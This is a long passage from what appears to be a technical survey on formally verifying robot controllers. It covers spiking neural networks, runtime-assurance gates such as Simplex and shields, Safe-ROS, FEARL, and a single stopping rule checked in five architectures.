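At every step, each neuron either fires or doesn't, so a network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿᵀ firing patterns over T steps. An ordinary ReLU network with ten units has at most 1,024 activation patterns, but ten spiking neurons over ten steps have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A refractory period reduces this number but still leaves it very large. If no neuron can fire in two consecutive steps, each has 144 possible patterns over ten steps instead of 1,024, and the network has up to about 4 × 10²¹.

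The stored potential also makes verification harder because the same input can have different effects. A single spike brings the neuron in the example to 0.7, but if a potential of 0.6 remains from earlier inputs, the same spike brings it to 1 and it fires. A proof must therefore either assume a starting potential or cover every possible one.

Because of the reset, extra input can also prevent a spike. The neuron fires at step 3 if it receives input spikes at steps 2 and 3. If it also receives one at step 1, it fires at step 2, resets, and reaches only 0.7 at step 3. Checking only the input with the most spikes can therefore miss the worst case.

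### Neurons as timed automata

De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, modelled each neuron as a timed automaton (a state machine with a clock) and analysed the model with the model checker UPPAAL. Each neuron collects spikes for a fixed accumulation period, then updates its potential and either fires or does not. If it fires, it ignores all input until its refractory period ends. Another automaton can supply the network with every possible sequence of input spikes that has a minimum gap between spikes, much as AJPF supplies a BDI agent with every combination of percepts.

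For a single neuron, the group showed that output spikes are always at least one accumulation period plus one refractory period apart. They also checked that a steady input produces a regular output and that enough spikes within one accumulation period make the neuron fire.

A short calculation is enough to verify some properties. If the total input per period never exceeds a, the potential always stays below a / (1 − λ), so a neuron with a threshold at or above this value never fires. For the neuron in the example, the limit is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. With a spike at every step, its potential would rise to 0.7, 1.05, 1.225 and so on, approaching but never reaching 1.4. If an engineer had set the threshold of the neuron that triggers the brakes to 1.4, this calculation would reveal the mistake without any testing.

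De Maria and colleagues also used the model checker to find weights. In a network of four neurons, the last neuron was supposed to fire every 20 time units but stayed silent because all the weights were 0.1. When the model checker returned a counterexample, an algorithm worked backwards from the silent neuron and raised the weights of the connections leading to it. After three rounds, all the weights were 0.3 and the property held. In another four-neuron network, where the neurons inhibit one another, the method found weights with which the first neuron always wins and the network settles by time 70. A robot could use such a circuit to choose one side of a pillar and stick to its choice.

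### Neurons that fire with a probability

Biological neurons don't always respond to the same input in the same way. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, represent this variability with a neuron whose probability of firing rises in steps as its potential increases. After a spike, the neuron cannot fire at first, then fires with reduced probability for a while. The probabilistic model checker PRISM can analyse networks of these neurons.

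The group checked seven properties on circuits of one to three neurons, each in less than 0.4 seconds. For two neurons that inhibit each other, PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that one eventually stops firing permanently while the other keeps firing. In the three-neuron circuit, two neurons feed a third. With one set of weights, the first neuron alone could make the third fire, and with another, the third could fire only if both of the others did. A robot might use the first arrangement to let one sensor stop it, and the second to require signals from both sensors before it moves.

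The contracts in the paper's title could help verify larger networks. A contract states what a circuit guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Suppose each of three circuits in a row responds within 10 milliseconds with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever the others do. A verifier can then conclude that the whole chain responds within 30 milliseconds with a probability of at least 0.97, without exploring the joint states of the three circuits. Yao and colleagues describe this as a goal, but they still write each property directly for PRISM and say that guarantees for whole networks remain largely future work.

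Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, measured how fast the number of reachable states grows when neurons form a chain:

| Neurons in the chain | With refractory periods | Without refractory periods | After abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |

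The abstraction in the last column groups similar potentials and rounds the weights, which range from −100 to 100, to whole numbers from −3 to 3. In theory, this makes the model about 17 times smaller for each neuron, or almost 90,000 times smaller for four. The number of reachable states falls much less, from 6,917 to 88 for four neurons, a factor of 79. The 6,917 comes from the middle column, which is the fair comparison because the formula for the abstracted neurons has no refractory states.

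The rounding can also change the answer. An input with a weight of 80 should make a neuron with a threshold of 80 fire. After rescaling, the weight rounds to 2 and the threshold to 3, so the neuron does not fire. Conversely, two inputs with weights of 50 should not reach a threshold of 120, but each weight rounds to 2 and the threshold rounds to 4, so the neuron fires.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements occur only in a "gray zone" around the threshold. But for a neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 120, their formula guarantees agreement only if the weighted input is below about 87 or above about 187. Two inputs can supply at most 200, so the zone covers half of that range. Finer rounding narrows the zone but adds states, and closing it would remove the whole saving. If a neuron is below its threshold and its input stops, it never fires, and this guarantee holds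 exactly.

The group estimates that a computer with two gigabytes for the model checker's diagrams can handle a chain of about four full neurons without the abstraction and eight with it. Even small robot controllers have more neurons than that. These verification tools are mainly for studying how small biological circuits behave.

### Solving for a spiking controller

Engineers often build a spiking controller by training an ordinary ReLU network and converting it. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024), Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the converted network can give commands that the original never would. In their networks, a spike can have any whole-number size. If a neuron with a threshold of 1 reaches a potential of 4.6, it emits a spike of size 4 and keeps the remaining 0.6.

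The conversion introduces rounding errors, which the network reduces by running for several steps and averaging its output. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden neurons receive 4.6 and 0.5 at every step. The original network would add these and output 5.1. The average output of the spiking version is 4 after one step, 5 after two, 4.67 after three and 5 after six. More steps usually, but not always, bring the average closer to the original output, and they take more time and energy.

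Gupta and colleagues wrote the equations for all neurons and steps as a single problem for the solver Gurobi, which searches for an input that pushes the output out of its allowed range. This resembles the combinatorial method for control loops, except that the steps are the network's rather than the robot's. With 50 hidden neurons and six steps, the problem needs 300 yes-or-no variables, compared with 50 for the original network.

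They tested five controllers from earlier verification competitions. The spiking version of each had to stay within the range of commands the original network could give in one control step, and the solver proved this for two of them. The first, for a simple pendulum model, had ten hidden neurons and ran for ten steps, and the solver took 0.07 seconds. The second, for a double pendulum, had 50 hidden neurons and ran for six steps, and the solver took 3.7 seconds.

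The other three controllers violated their ranges at every number of steps tested, although they closely matched the original on average. For a single pendulum, the mean squared error was about 0.001 after 19 steps, but the output could exceed its limit by 0.014, and by 0.032 after 20 steps. Tests on 500 random inputs found these violations. Calculating how large they could become took much longer, up to 2.8 hours for the pendulum and 6.6 hours for the larger of two cruise controllers.

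The model leaves out the pendulum's motion, so neither a violation nor a proof establishes whether the pendulum stays up. Gupta and colleagues plan to add this motion. Their encoding also starts every neuron at zero potential, so a proof covers the robot only if the chip clears all potentials before each decision.

In 2023, Banerjee and colleagues encoded leaky integrate-and-fire networks for another kind of solver, but for classification. Gupta and colleagues found that this encoding could not handle their larger controllers. Pradhan and colleagues, also in 2023, did include the physical system, modelling both it and the spiking controller as timed automata. They acknowledged that this scales poorly and proposed statistical verification as an alternative.

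### Bounds for spikes

Bound propagation avoids listing the firing patterns. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to spiking networks with two methods. S-IBP passes intervals through the network, and S-CROWN uses linear bounds. A neuron certainly stays silent if the whole range of its potential lies below the threshold, and certainly fires if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes the threshold, the neuron may do either, so the method must allow for both outcomes, including the reset after a spike.

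The neuron from the first example shows how this loses precision. Suppose spikes arrive at steps 1 and 3, and one may also arrive at step 2. The potential at step 2 then lies between 0.35 and 1.05. This range includes the threshold, so S-IBP allows any stored potential from 0 to 1. Half of that remains at step 3, and the new spike adds 0.7, which gives a range from 0.7 to 1.2. The neuron therefore appears able to fire at step 3.

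In fact, it cannot. The neuron reaches 0.875 without the input spike at step 2, while with that spike it fires at step 2, resets and reaches 0.7. S-CROWN gives the same upper limit of 1.2 here. Checking the two possible inputs separately gives the right answer, but the number of cases doubles with every uncertain spike.

Liang and colleagues used the bounds mainly to train image classifiers. On three sets of small images, training reduced the error under attack by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss in ordinary accuracy. They state that they can certify an input made of spikes only after someone has chosen which spikes may change. They cannot certify it against every possible choice of, say, ten changes. An input with 1,000 places where a spike can occur has about 2.6 × 10²³ such choices.

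### Are spiking networks inherently more robust?

The claim that spiking networks are inherently more robust to adversarial attacks goes back largely to *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020). On two sets of small photographs, their spiking networks stayed more accurate under attack than comparable ordinary networks, especially when the attacker had no access to the network's internals. The paper gives two plausible reasons. Turning an image into spikes rounds off small changes, and the leak makes a neuron lose part of its input.

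But these attacks follow the network's gradient, which measures how much a small change in the input changes the output. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so attackers must replace the jump with a smooth curve. If they choose a poor curve, the attack fails and the network looks more robust than it is.

Later work also suggests that spiking alone does not make a network robust enough, and that robustness depends on the neural code and the training. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, found that codes based on precise spike timing improved robustness. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) treats adversarial robustness as an open problem and achieves it by converting an ordinary network already trained to resist attacks. Kaczmarek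 likewise trained the rover's network on adversarial examples and added several other defences.

Average accuracy can also hide errors caused by small changes in spike timing. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) took 100 recordings of spoken commands, represented as spike counts in 5-millisecond intervals. He tested every possible move of one count to a neighbouring interval, 725,070 in all, and recorded how the network classified each result. Average accuracy rose from 84.00% to 84.54% because the moves corrected more mistakes than they caused.

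This average does not show that the harmful moves were concentrated in a few recordings. The network originally classified 84 of the 100 recordings correctly, and for 13 of these, at least one move made the answer wrong. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves. Searches with a limited number of trials, including one guided by gradients, missed some of the vulnerable recordings. The gradient search found all 13 only after trying 73% of the possible moves for the correctly classified recordings.

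For the other 71 recordings, the exhaustive test shows that no single move of this kind changes a correct answer in the software tested. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical for larger changes, since each recording has about 7,000 single moves but roughly 26 million pairs of them. The network was a speech classifier, so the numbers don't apply to a robot controller. But Kaczmarek's rover is meant to withstand an attacker who shifts spikes by up to 4 milliseconds, a change of similar size.

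### From the verified model to the chip

Even on ordinary computers, a spiking network may not behave exactly like its model. In Dikmen's tests, the order in which the software processed a batch of recordings changed 531 labels, because one recording could influence another through some of the neurons. Keeping the recordings separate removed the effect. Dikmen also took the 25,820 moves that had changed a label and replayed them on a different type of processor. The two processors gave different results for 26 of them.

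Zandian Jazi and colleagues generate their simulator and their PRISM model from the same network description, so both use the same equations. This reduces the differences between the model and the simulation, but a chip may still behave differently. An analogue chip stores potentials as electrical quantities and cannot set every weight exactly. The neuron in the first example should fire when spikes arrive at steps 1 and 2. If its weight is 5% too low, at 0.665 instead of 0.7, its potential reaches only 0.9975 and it does not fire.

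Asynchronous chips have no common time step, whereas the timed automata model spikes as travelling instantly and leave out their exact order within an accumulation period. Suppose the potential in the example decays continuously, halving over each step, and the second spike arrives a quarter of a step late. The potential then reaches 0.994 and the neuron doesn't fire, but a model that rounds the arrival time to the nearest step predicts that it does.

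Whether a proof applies also depends on the chip's speed. Gupta and colleagues calculated how many network steps fit between two commands by assuming an execution time for each step, which was 20 milliseconds for the cruise controllers. If a slower chip has to stop the network early, a proof for the full number of steps no longer applies.

Probabilistic models can include such variation, but someone has to measure how often it occurs on the actual chip. An engineer can also prove the property for a range of weights instead of a single value, but this works only if the design leaves enough margin. The neuron needs a weight of at least 0.667 and less than 0.8 to fire for spikes at steps 1 and 2 but not for spikes at steps 1 and 3. If the weight were set to 0.73 instead of 0.7, the neuron would respond correctly in both cases even with an error of 8% in either direction.

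## Combined architectures: a small verified part that restrains the rest

Most working robots combine several designs, because each has a weakness that another can make up for. A logical planner may be too slow to dodge a moving person, a layered reactive program is fast but hard to explain, and no verifier can handle a large neural network. Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, in *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, conclude that neither purely symbolic robots nor robots built only from neural networks and feedback controllers are satisfactory in practice. A combination can also leave less to verify. If one small part has final control over the wheels, an engineer can verify that part and leave the rest unproved.

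### Planners, agents and controllers in layers

A three-layer robot has a planner at the top and feedback controllers at the bottom. The middle layer starts the controllers that each step of the plan needs and reacts when a step fails. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* contrasts this design with the older cycle, in which the robot senses, plans and acts in turn. The three layers can run at the same time, so the robot keeps sensing while it plans. The Remote Agent had a similar structure, and an error in its middle layer, the Executive, made it stop responding even though nothing was wrong with its plan.

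An engineer could check the plan with a validator, the middle layer with a model checker and the controllers with reachability analysis. But if the planner relies on the robot being able to drive through any open door, the engineer also has to show that the controllers can steer it through.

In another pattern, a symbolic agent makes the high-level choices and uses learned components for the rest. In one waste-sorting robot, computer vision identifies the items on a tray, a BDI agent decides which to compost, recycle or send to landfill, and a control system moves the arm. An abstraction engine turns streams of numbers into statements the agent can use, such as "too close", and turns the agent's decisions into motor commands. As with the aircraft agent, a proof about these decisions does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true, since the vision software could mistake a brick for paper.

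Dennis, Cucco and Fisher also want the agent to reconfigure the robot when something breaks. After several failed grasps, for example, the agent might conclude that a camera is faulty, switch to two less precise ones and check whether its plans still work. This is useful when no engineer can reach the robot, but any proof that assumed the first camera's accuracy no longer applies.

If a robot's software has no such agent at its centre, engineers can add one as a governor, which only approves or rejects proposed actions. Arkin proposed such a governor for military drones, to block plans it classifies as unethical.

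### Simplex and the takeover condition

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, which applies a similar idea to controllers. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the robot. A switch hands control to a simple fallback controller before the robot reaches a state in which the fallback could no longer keep it safe.

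The complex controller can also be a person. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then pulled it out of the dive.

To guarantee safety, an engineer has to prove three things:

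- There is a region R of states from which the fallback always keeps the robot safe.
- The switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if the robot will still be in R at the next check.
- The complex controller cannot send commands to the motors except through the switch.

The engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the complex controller, and can retrain it without repeating the proof.

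Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed v, and the fallback brakes with deceleration b. The robot needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so R contains every state in which it has at least that much room. If the switch checks every T seconds and the complex controller can accelerate by up to a, the controller may stay in charge only if the distance d satisfies

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot might cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it might have reached by then. At one metre per second, with a and b both 1 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot needs half a metre to stop, but the switch must act 0.71 metres from the wall. A switch set to half a metre would leave the complex controller in charge at 0.51 metres, and the robot could hit the wall. The proof also assumes that the wall stays still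 and that the brakes work as well as the model predicts.

If the engineer can prove the fallback safe only in a small region, the switch has to interrupt the complex controller often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a path-following robot several fallbacks and choose between them as conditions change. This enlarges the region in which the complex controller may act. The proof must then also cover the switching between fallbacks, because switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

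A shield replaces a single unsafe action and then lets the complex controller continue, whereas Simplex hands over control. For continuous commands such as speed, a safety filter can compute the smallest change that keeps the robot on the safe side of a barrier function. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters must solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs and can cause chattering, where the command switches rapidly back and forth.

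### Retries and ambiguous sensor readings

Simplex switches, shields and learned action checkers all act as a gate between an unverified program and the motors. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when a proof about the gate is enough, whatever program is behind it. Many gates test each proposed action separately and accept an unsafe one with some small probability α. If the program can try again after each rejection, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k unsafe proposals is

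1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5%, this is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The learned checker that Sun and colleagues built for VLAs passed 2% of invalid actions and allowed five attempts. If all five attempts were invalid and the checker's errors were independent, it would pass one almost 10% of the time.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate should first compute the whole set of actions it would accept, without looking at the proposals. What matters then is the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is at most ε at each of T steps, and the proof about the fallback fails with probability at most η, then

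probability of a violation ≤ Tε + η

This holds even if someone replaces the program behind the gate with a hostile one, but the bound grows with time. At ten decisions per second and an ε of one in a million, the first term reaches 3.6% after an hour.

A gate also can't make up for sensors that fail to distinguish danger from safety. If an open doorway and a glass door give identical readings, a gate that lets the robot through the doorway 90% of the time will also let it drive into the glass 90% of the time. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a gate can be both safer and more useful only if the readings for the two situations differ more.

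### Safe-ROS: a one-plan agent that stops a robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a BDI agent to stop a robot designed to inspect stored nuclear waste. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, runs the widely used middleware ROS (Robot Operating System). Its unverified navigation software estimates the robot's position from lidar (laser range) readings, plans a route and sends velocity commands to the wheels.

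The agent enforces one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. Its whole program is one plan in Gwendolen:

    +too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;

The guard is always true, so the plan applies whenever the agent acquires the belief "too close". The agent then sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". Java code around the agent supplies the belief "too close" when the smallest lidar reading is below 0.05 metres. Another program, the interceptor, normally forwards velocity commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but after a stop signal it sends zero speed instead.

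The group used AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, to verify that

always (B too_close → eventually B stopped)

The formula has "eventually" where the requirement has "immediately", because AJPF has no clock. The plan adds the belief "stopped" as soon as the agent has sent the signal, so the belief doesn't mean that the wheels have stopped.

It is also unclear how much the check tested. In the paper's listing of the test environment, the agent receives "stopped" at random but never "too close". If "too close" never occurs, the formula holds trivially, even for an agent with no plans. The listing is only an excerpt, so the full code may generate "too close", but Benjumea and colleagues do not report checking that it can occur. The RAVON group did make this kind of check for its "if … then" properties. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the model checker ever ran the plan. The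 random "stopped" is not a problem, because AJPF also explores runs in which it never arrives.

For the interceptor, the group wrote a model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny automatically proved that any velocity command becomes zero after a stop request and otherwise passes through unchanged. However, the robot runs a Python program, which may differ from the model. According to the paper, the robot resumes driving once no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny model, only a message with the value False ends the stop, and the Java code printed in the paper sends only True. The model also outputs zero speed only when it receives another velocity command, so the proof does not show that the wheels would receive a command to stop if the navigation software crashed while the robot was moving.

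In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that the group adjusted the navigation settings to avoid unsafe routes, but the agent still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the group moved obstacles before and during the runs, and the robot stopped whenever it detected one within the limit. The paper doesn't report the number of trials.

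### What the two proofs leave open

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover perception errors, delayed messages or motor behaviour. The lidar measures distances from its own position, so a reading of 0.05 metres matches the requirement only if the sensor is at the robot's edge or other code corrects for the offset. The proofs also do not limit how long the robot takes to stop, and at half a metre per second it covers 0.05 metres in a tenth of a second. The Collision Monitor for the newer ROS 2, which ROS Index describes as an independent safety node below the navigation software, can keep the robot a set number of seconds from any collision instead of a fixed distance.

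A proof about the whole robot needs a chain of contracts, like those that Yao and colleagues propose for spiking circuits. For the warehouse robot's stopping rule, the chain might be:

- The sensor software reports any obstacle within one metre in at most 0.1 seconds.
- The agent sends a stop signal at most 0.05 seconds after a report.
- The interceptor sends zero speed at most 0.05 seconds after the signal.
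- The wheels stop at most 0.25 seconds after that command.

Together, these imply that the robot stops within 0.45 seconds. Safe-ROS addresses the agent and the interceptor but without time limits, and it assumes the sensor and wheels work. *Verification of system wide safety properties of ROS applications* presents HAROS, a tool that extracts the structure of a system from its ROS code. Engineers can use it to specify both single nodes and the whole system, including time limits, in the same language.

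Safe-ROS also lacks full independence between the agent and the navigation software. They are written in different programming languages but share a lidar, a computer and some ROS packages, so one sensor fault could make both fail together, as with a VLA and its learned checker. Benjumea and colleagues say the two parts should eventually have separate computers and sensors. But separate hardware is not enough if both parts run the same software. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

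They also concede that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. An agent becomes more useful if the robot needs a more complicated response, such as returning to a door. They leave such responses for future work.

### FEARL: a small network that chooses the action

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, put the verified part inside the learned policy. In their design, FEARL, a large controller turns the camera image and the instruction into a context vector, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The controller is built on a foundation model, a network trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines the context vector with readings from simple safety sensors and chooses the action.

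Verification covers only the small network. On the indoor robot, the network's safety sensors are 11 lidar rays spread over the half-circle in front. Under one rule, the network must not choose "forward" if the three middle rays all read 0.2 metres or less, whatever the context vector contains. A proof of this rule holds even if the foundation model misreads the image.

Training does not make the small network obey the rules everywhere. Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe therefore searches for regions of the input space in which it does. In these certified regions, the robot executes the network's action without a further check. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation:

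| Test | Certified volume | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dot in a square | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

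The offline analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shield prevented all violations in these tests, but even 300 independent episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of 1%.

The VLA version's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. A run can last 500 steps, so the shield could replace five or six actions in one run. The VLA version had a larger certified volume than the custom controller, but the shield replaced nine times as many of its actions. Corsi and colleagues explain that the override rate depends on the size of the uncertified region and on how often the robot enters it and proposes unsafe actions there.

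### Why the certificate is probabilistic

An exact verifier checks whether all of a given region is safe, and the whole input space here would fail. ε-ProVe maps out the safe part by sampling. If 0.5% of a region is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random points all miss the unsafe part is 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Sampling can therefore give high confidence that little of a certified region is unsafe, but it can't rule out a small unsafe pocket. In the simulated tests, Corsi and colleagues aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe.

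That limit applies to volume, but a robot may spend much of its time in a small part of the input space. The indoor rules apply to only about 1% of all possible lidar readings by volume, and every action is allowed for the rest. If the certified volume is a share of all inputs, as the paper states, the tolerated error could cover about two-fifths of the inputs to which a rule applies.

Checking every action against the rules would close this gap, and for the indoor robot it would take only a few comparisons per step. Corsi and colleagues prefer to verify first because shields can be slow when commands are continuous and there are many constraints. An engineer who relies on a shield alone also doesn't learn before deployment how much the policy will depend on it.

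The robot can follow the rules and still hit something. Each indoor rule applies only when at least two neighbouring rays give low readings. The rays are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at a distance of 0.2 metres, so a thin table leg may register on only one ray or none. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward. These are the robot's only actions, so the shield has no safe action to substitute.

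Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the policy on a real wheeled robot. With the shield, it reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, its success rate was the same, but it collided in 28% of episodes. Eighteen episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 15%. For this version, ε-ProVe used only 100 points. By the calculation above, there is a 61% chance that all 100 would miss an unsafe area covering 0.5% of a region, which is hard to reconcile with the reported confidence of 97.6%.

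The real robot also treats a missing lidar reading as three metres of free space. Glass may return no signal, so the robot could drive towards a glass wall even while its small network satisfies every rule.

### When the safe action is not safe

Safe-ROS and many other systems rely on a stopped robot being safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models another nuclear inspection robot with a safety wrapper. If the radiation dose exceeds a critical threshold, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it, possibly from the most dangerous part of the building. Benjumea and colleagues likewise say that stopping near a hazard may not be safe. Driving back to a door would often be better, but the fallback would then need a map, a position estimate and a route, and someone would have to verify all three. An aircraft can't use stopping as a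 fallback.

A safe action can still make the task impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mainly check for collisions and other local dangers, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a series of safe detours could leave a delivery robot without enough charge to get home. To prevent this, the gate would also have to check the remaining route and battery charge, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

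Other hazards can't be expressed as rules about lidar distances or the robot's position. Corsi and colleagues give the example that a robot should not put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. To enforce this rule, a shield would have to recognise the cup and the edge from camera images, so it would depend on another trained network.

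## One stopping rule checked in five architectures

Suppose a robot drives straight towards an obstacle at its top speed of one metre per second. It decides every 0.1 seconds whether to keep driving, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs 1²/(2 × 2), or 0.25 metres, to stop. It may also cover 0.1 metres between two decisions, so it needs 0.35 metres in all. If it must command a stop whenever the obstacle is within 0.4 metres, it has a margin of 0.05 metres. The rule is:

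always (distance reading ≤ 0.4 m → stop command)

The braking calculation is the same for every architecture, and only the proof that the decision-maker obeys the rule differs. The margin also has to cover computing time, because at top speed the robot travels a centimetre every hundredth of a second. The stop command must therefore come less than 0.05 seconds after the reading.

The calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a similar result for moving obstacles. It adds Vv/b to the braking distance v²/(2b) to account for how far an obstacle with top speed V can move while the robot brakes. For a person walking towards the robot at one metre per second, the added distance is 0.5 metres. The person covers another 0.1 metres before the robot's next decision, so the threshold would have to be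 at least 0.95 metres. Even then, the theorem only rules out contact while the robot is moving, so a person can still walk into it once it has stopped.

### As an axiom

In the situation calculus, the rule can be a precondition for driving on for another 0.1 seconds:

Poss(drive, s) ≡ reading(s) > 0.4

A theorem prover can derive the rule for this action in one step, because the axiom almost restates it. Other actions may still break the rule. Suppose the robot also has a push action, which moves it forwards to open doors. If the engineer forgot to give push the same precondition, the robot could use it to move into the obstacle.

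The engineer can find such gaps by giving a planner the goal "moving forwards with a reading of at most 0.4". Any plan that reaches this goal, such as "drive, drive, push", is a counterexample and shows which action lacks a precondition. The planner searches combinations of facts, and each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of combinations. For every new action, the engineer has to write a precondition and effects, then repeat the search.

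The program that carries out the plan must also reject impossible actions. If the robot might need more than 0.05 seconds to deduce what to do, it has to stop by default until it has an answer.

### As a behaviour that suppresses driving

In a layered robot, a module called Halt can check whether each distance reading is below 0.4 metres. If it is, Halt sends a speed of zero to the motors and suppresses all other speed commands for 0.1 seconds. Otherwise it sends nothing.

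A model checker searches the combined states of the modules, their timers and the waiting messages. Adding a module with eight states can make this search eight times as large, and every timer enlarges it further. A counterexample is a timed sequence of messages. Here it might show that Halt's next message arrives a millisecond late, just after the suppression ends, letting a drive command through first. The engineer can see which two times conflict and extend the suppression to 0.2 seconds.

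If someone adds a layer that sends commands to the same motors, the engineer must check the whole network again, even though a proof about Halt alone remains valid.

### As a BDI plan

A BDI agent doesn't receive the number 0.4. In the design of Dennis and colleagues, an abstraction engine compares the distance with a threshold and gives the agent a belief such as "too close". Two plans can then express the rule:

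    +too_close : {True} <- stop_moving;
    +!advance : {~B too_close} <- drive;

The first is almost the same as the plan in Safe-ROS, and the guard on the second keeps the agent from choosing to drive while it believes that something is too close. The engineer can ask AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, to prove that

always (B too_close → eventually A stop_moving)

AJPF searches the agent's possible beliefs, events and positions in its plans for every combination of percepts. Each additional yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations in a reasoning cycle. A counterexample lists the agent's beliefs and intentions at each step, so it shows both the wrong action and the reason for it. If the engineer also checks that the agent never drives while it believes "too close", AJPF might find a longer plan that the agent selected before the obstacle appeared. The agent no longer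 tests that plan's guard, so the plan can continue after the stop and send another drive command.

The engineer has to repeat the check after changing a plan, but not after changing the threshold, which is outside the agent's program. Because AJPF has no clock, the formula can hold even if the stop command comes too late to keep the robot from hitting the obstacle, so the engineer must check the timing separately. If a reasoning cycle takes 0.02 seconds and three other events are ahead of "too close" in the queue, the agent needs four cycles, or 0.08 seconds.

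### As a query about a ReLU network

Suppose a network receives the distance reading d, the speed and perhaps other measurements, and gives one score to "drive" and one to "stop". The robot takes the action with the higher score. The verifier has to answer this query:

Is there an input with 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.4 for which "drive" scores at least as high as "stop"?

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a query of this form to check that a robot on water never chooses to move left in certain states near a coastline. The paper points out that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information about safety. A network that fails at one point of the region gets the same result as one that fails in half of it.

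The verifier searches the network's activation patterns, and each added unit doubles the number of possible patterns. A counterexample is a single input, such as a reading of 0.37 metres at a speed of 0.9 metres per second. The engineer can replay it, but usually cannot trace the mistake to one weight. Engineers usually respond by training the network on more examples of this kind. Training can change every weight, so the whole query then has to be run again.

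### As a spiking-network query with a deadline

A spiking network needs a code that turns distance into spikes. Suppose it runs for ten steps per decision and has one input neuron for distance. This neuron fires once: at step 1 if the reading is at most 0.1 metres, at step 2 if it is at most 0.2 metres, and so on. The query is:

Is there an input with a distance spike at steps 1 to 4 for which the "stop" neuron does not fire by step 10?

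The deadline is necessary because a stop command at step 11 doesn't count for this decision. Step length also matters. Ten steps use one centimetre of the margin if each takes a millisecond, but ten centimetres if each takes ten milliseconds. With the longer steps, the robot may collide even though the network meets its deadline. For probabilistic neurons like those of Yao and colleagues, the engineer can ask for the lowest probability that "stop" fires in time.

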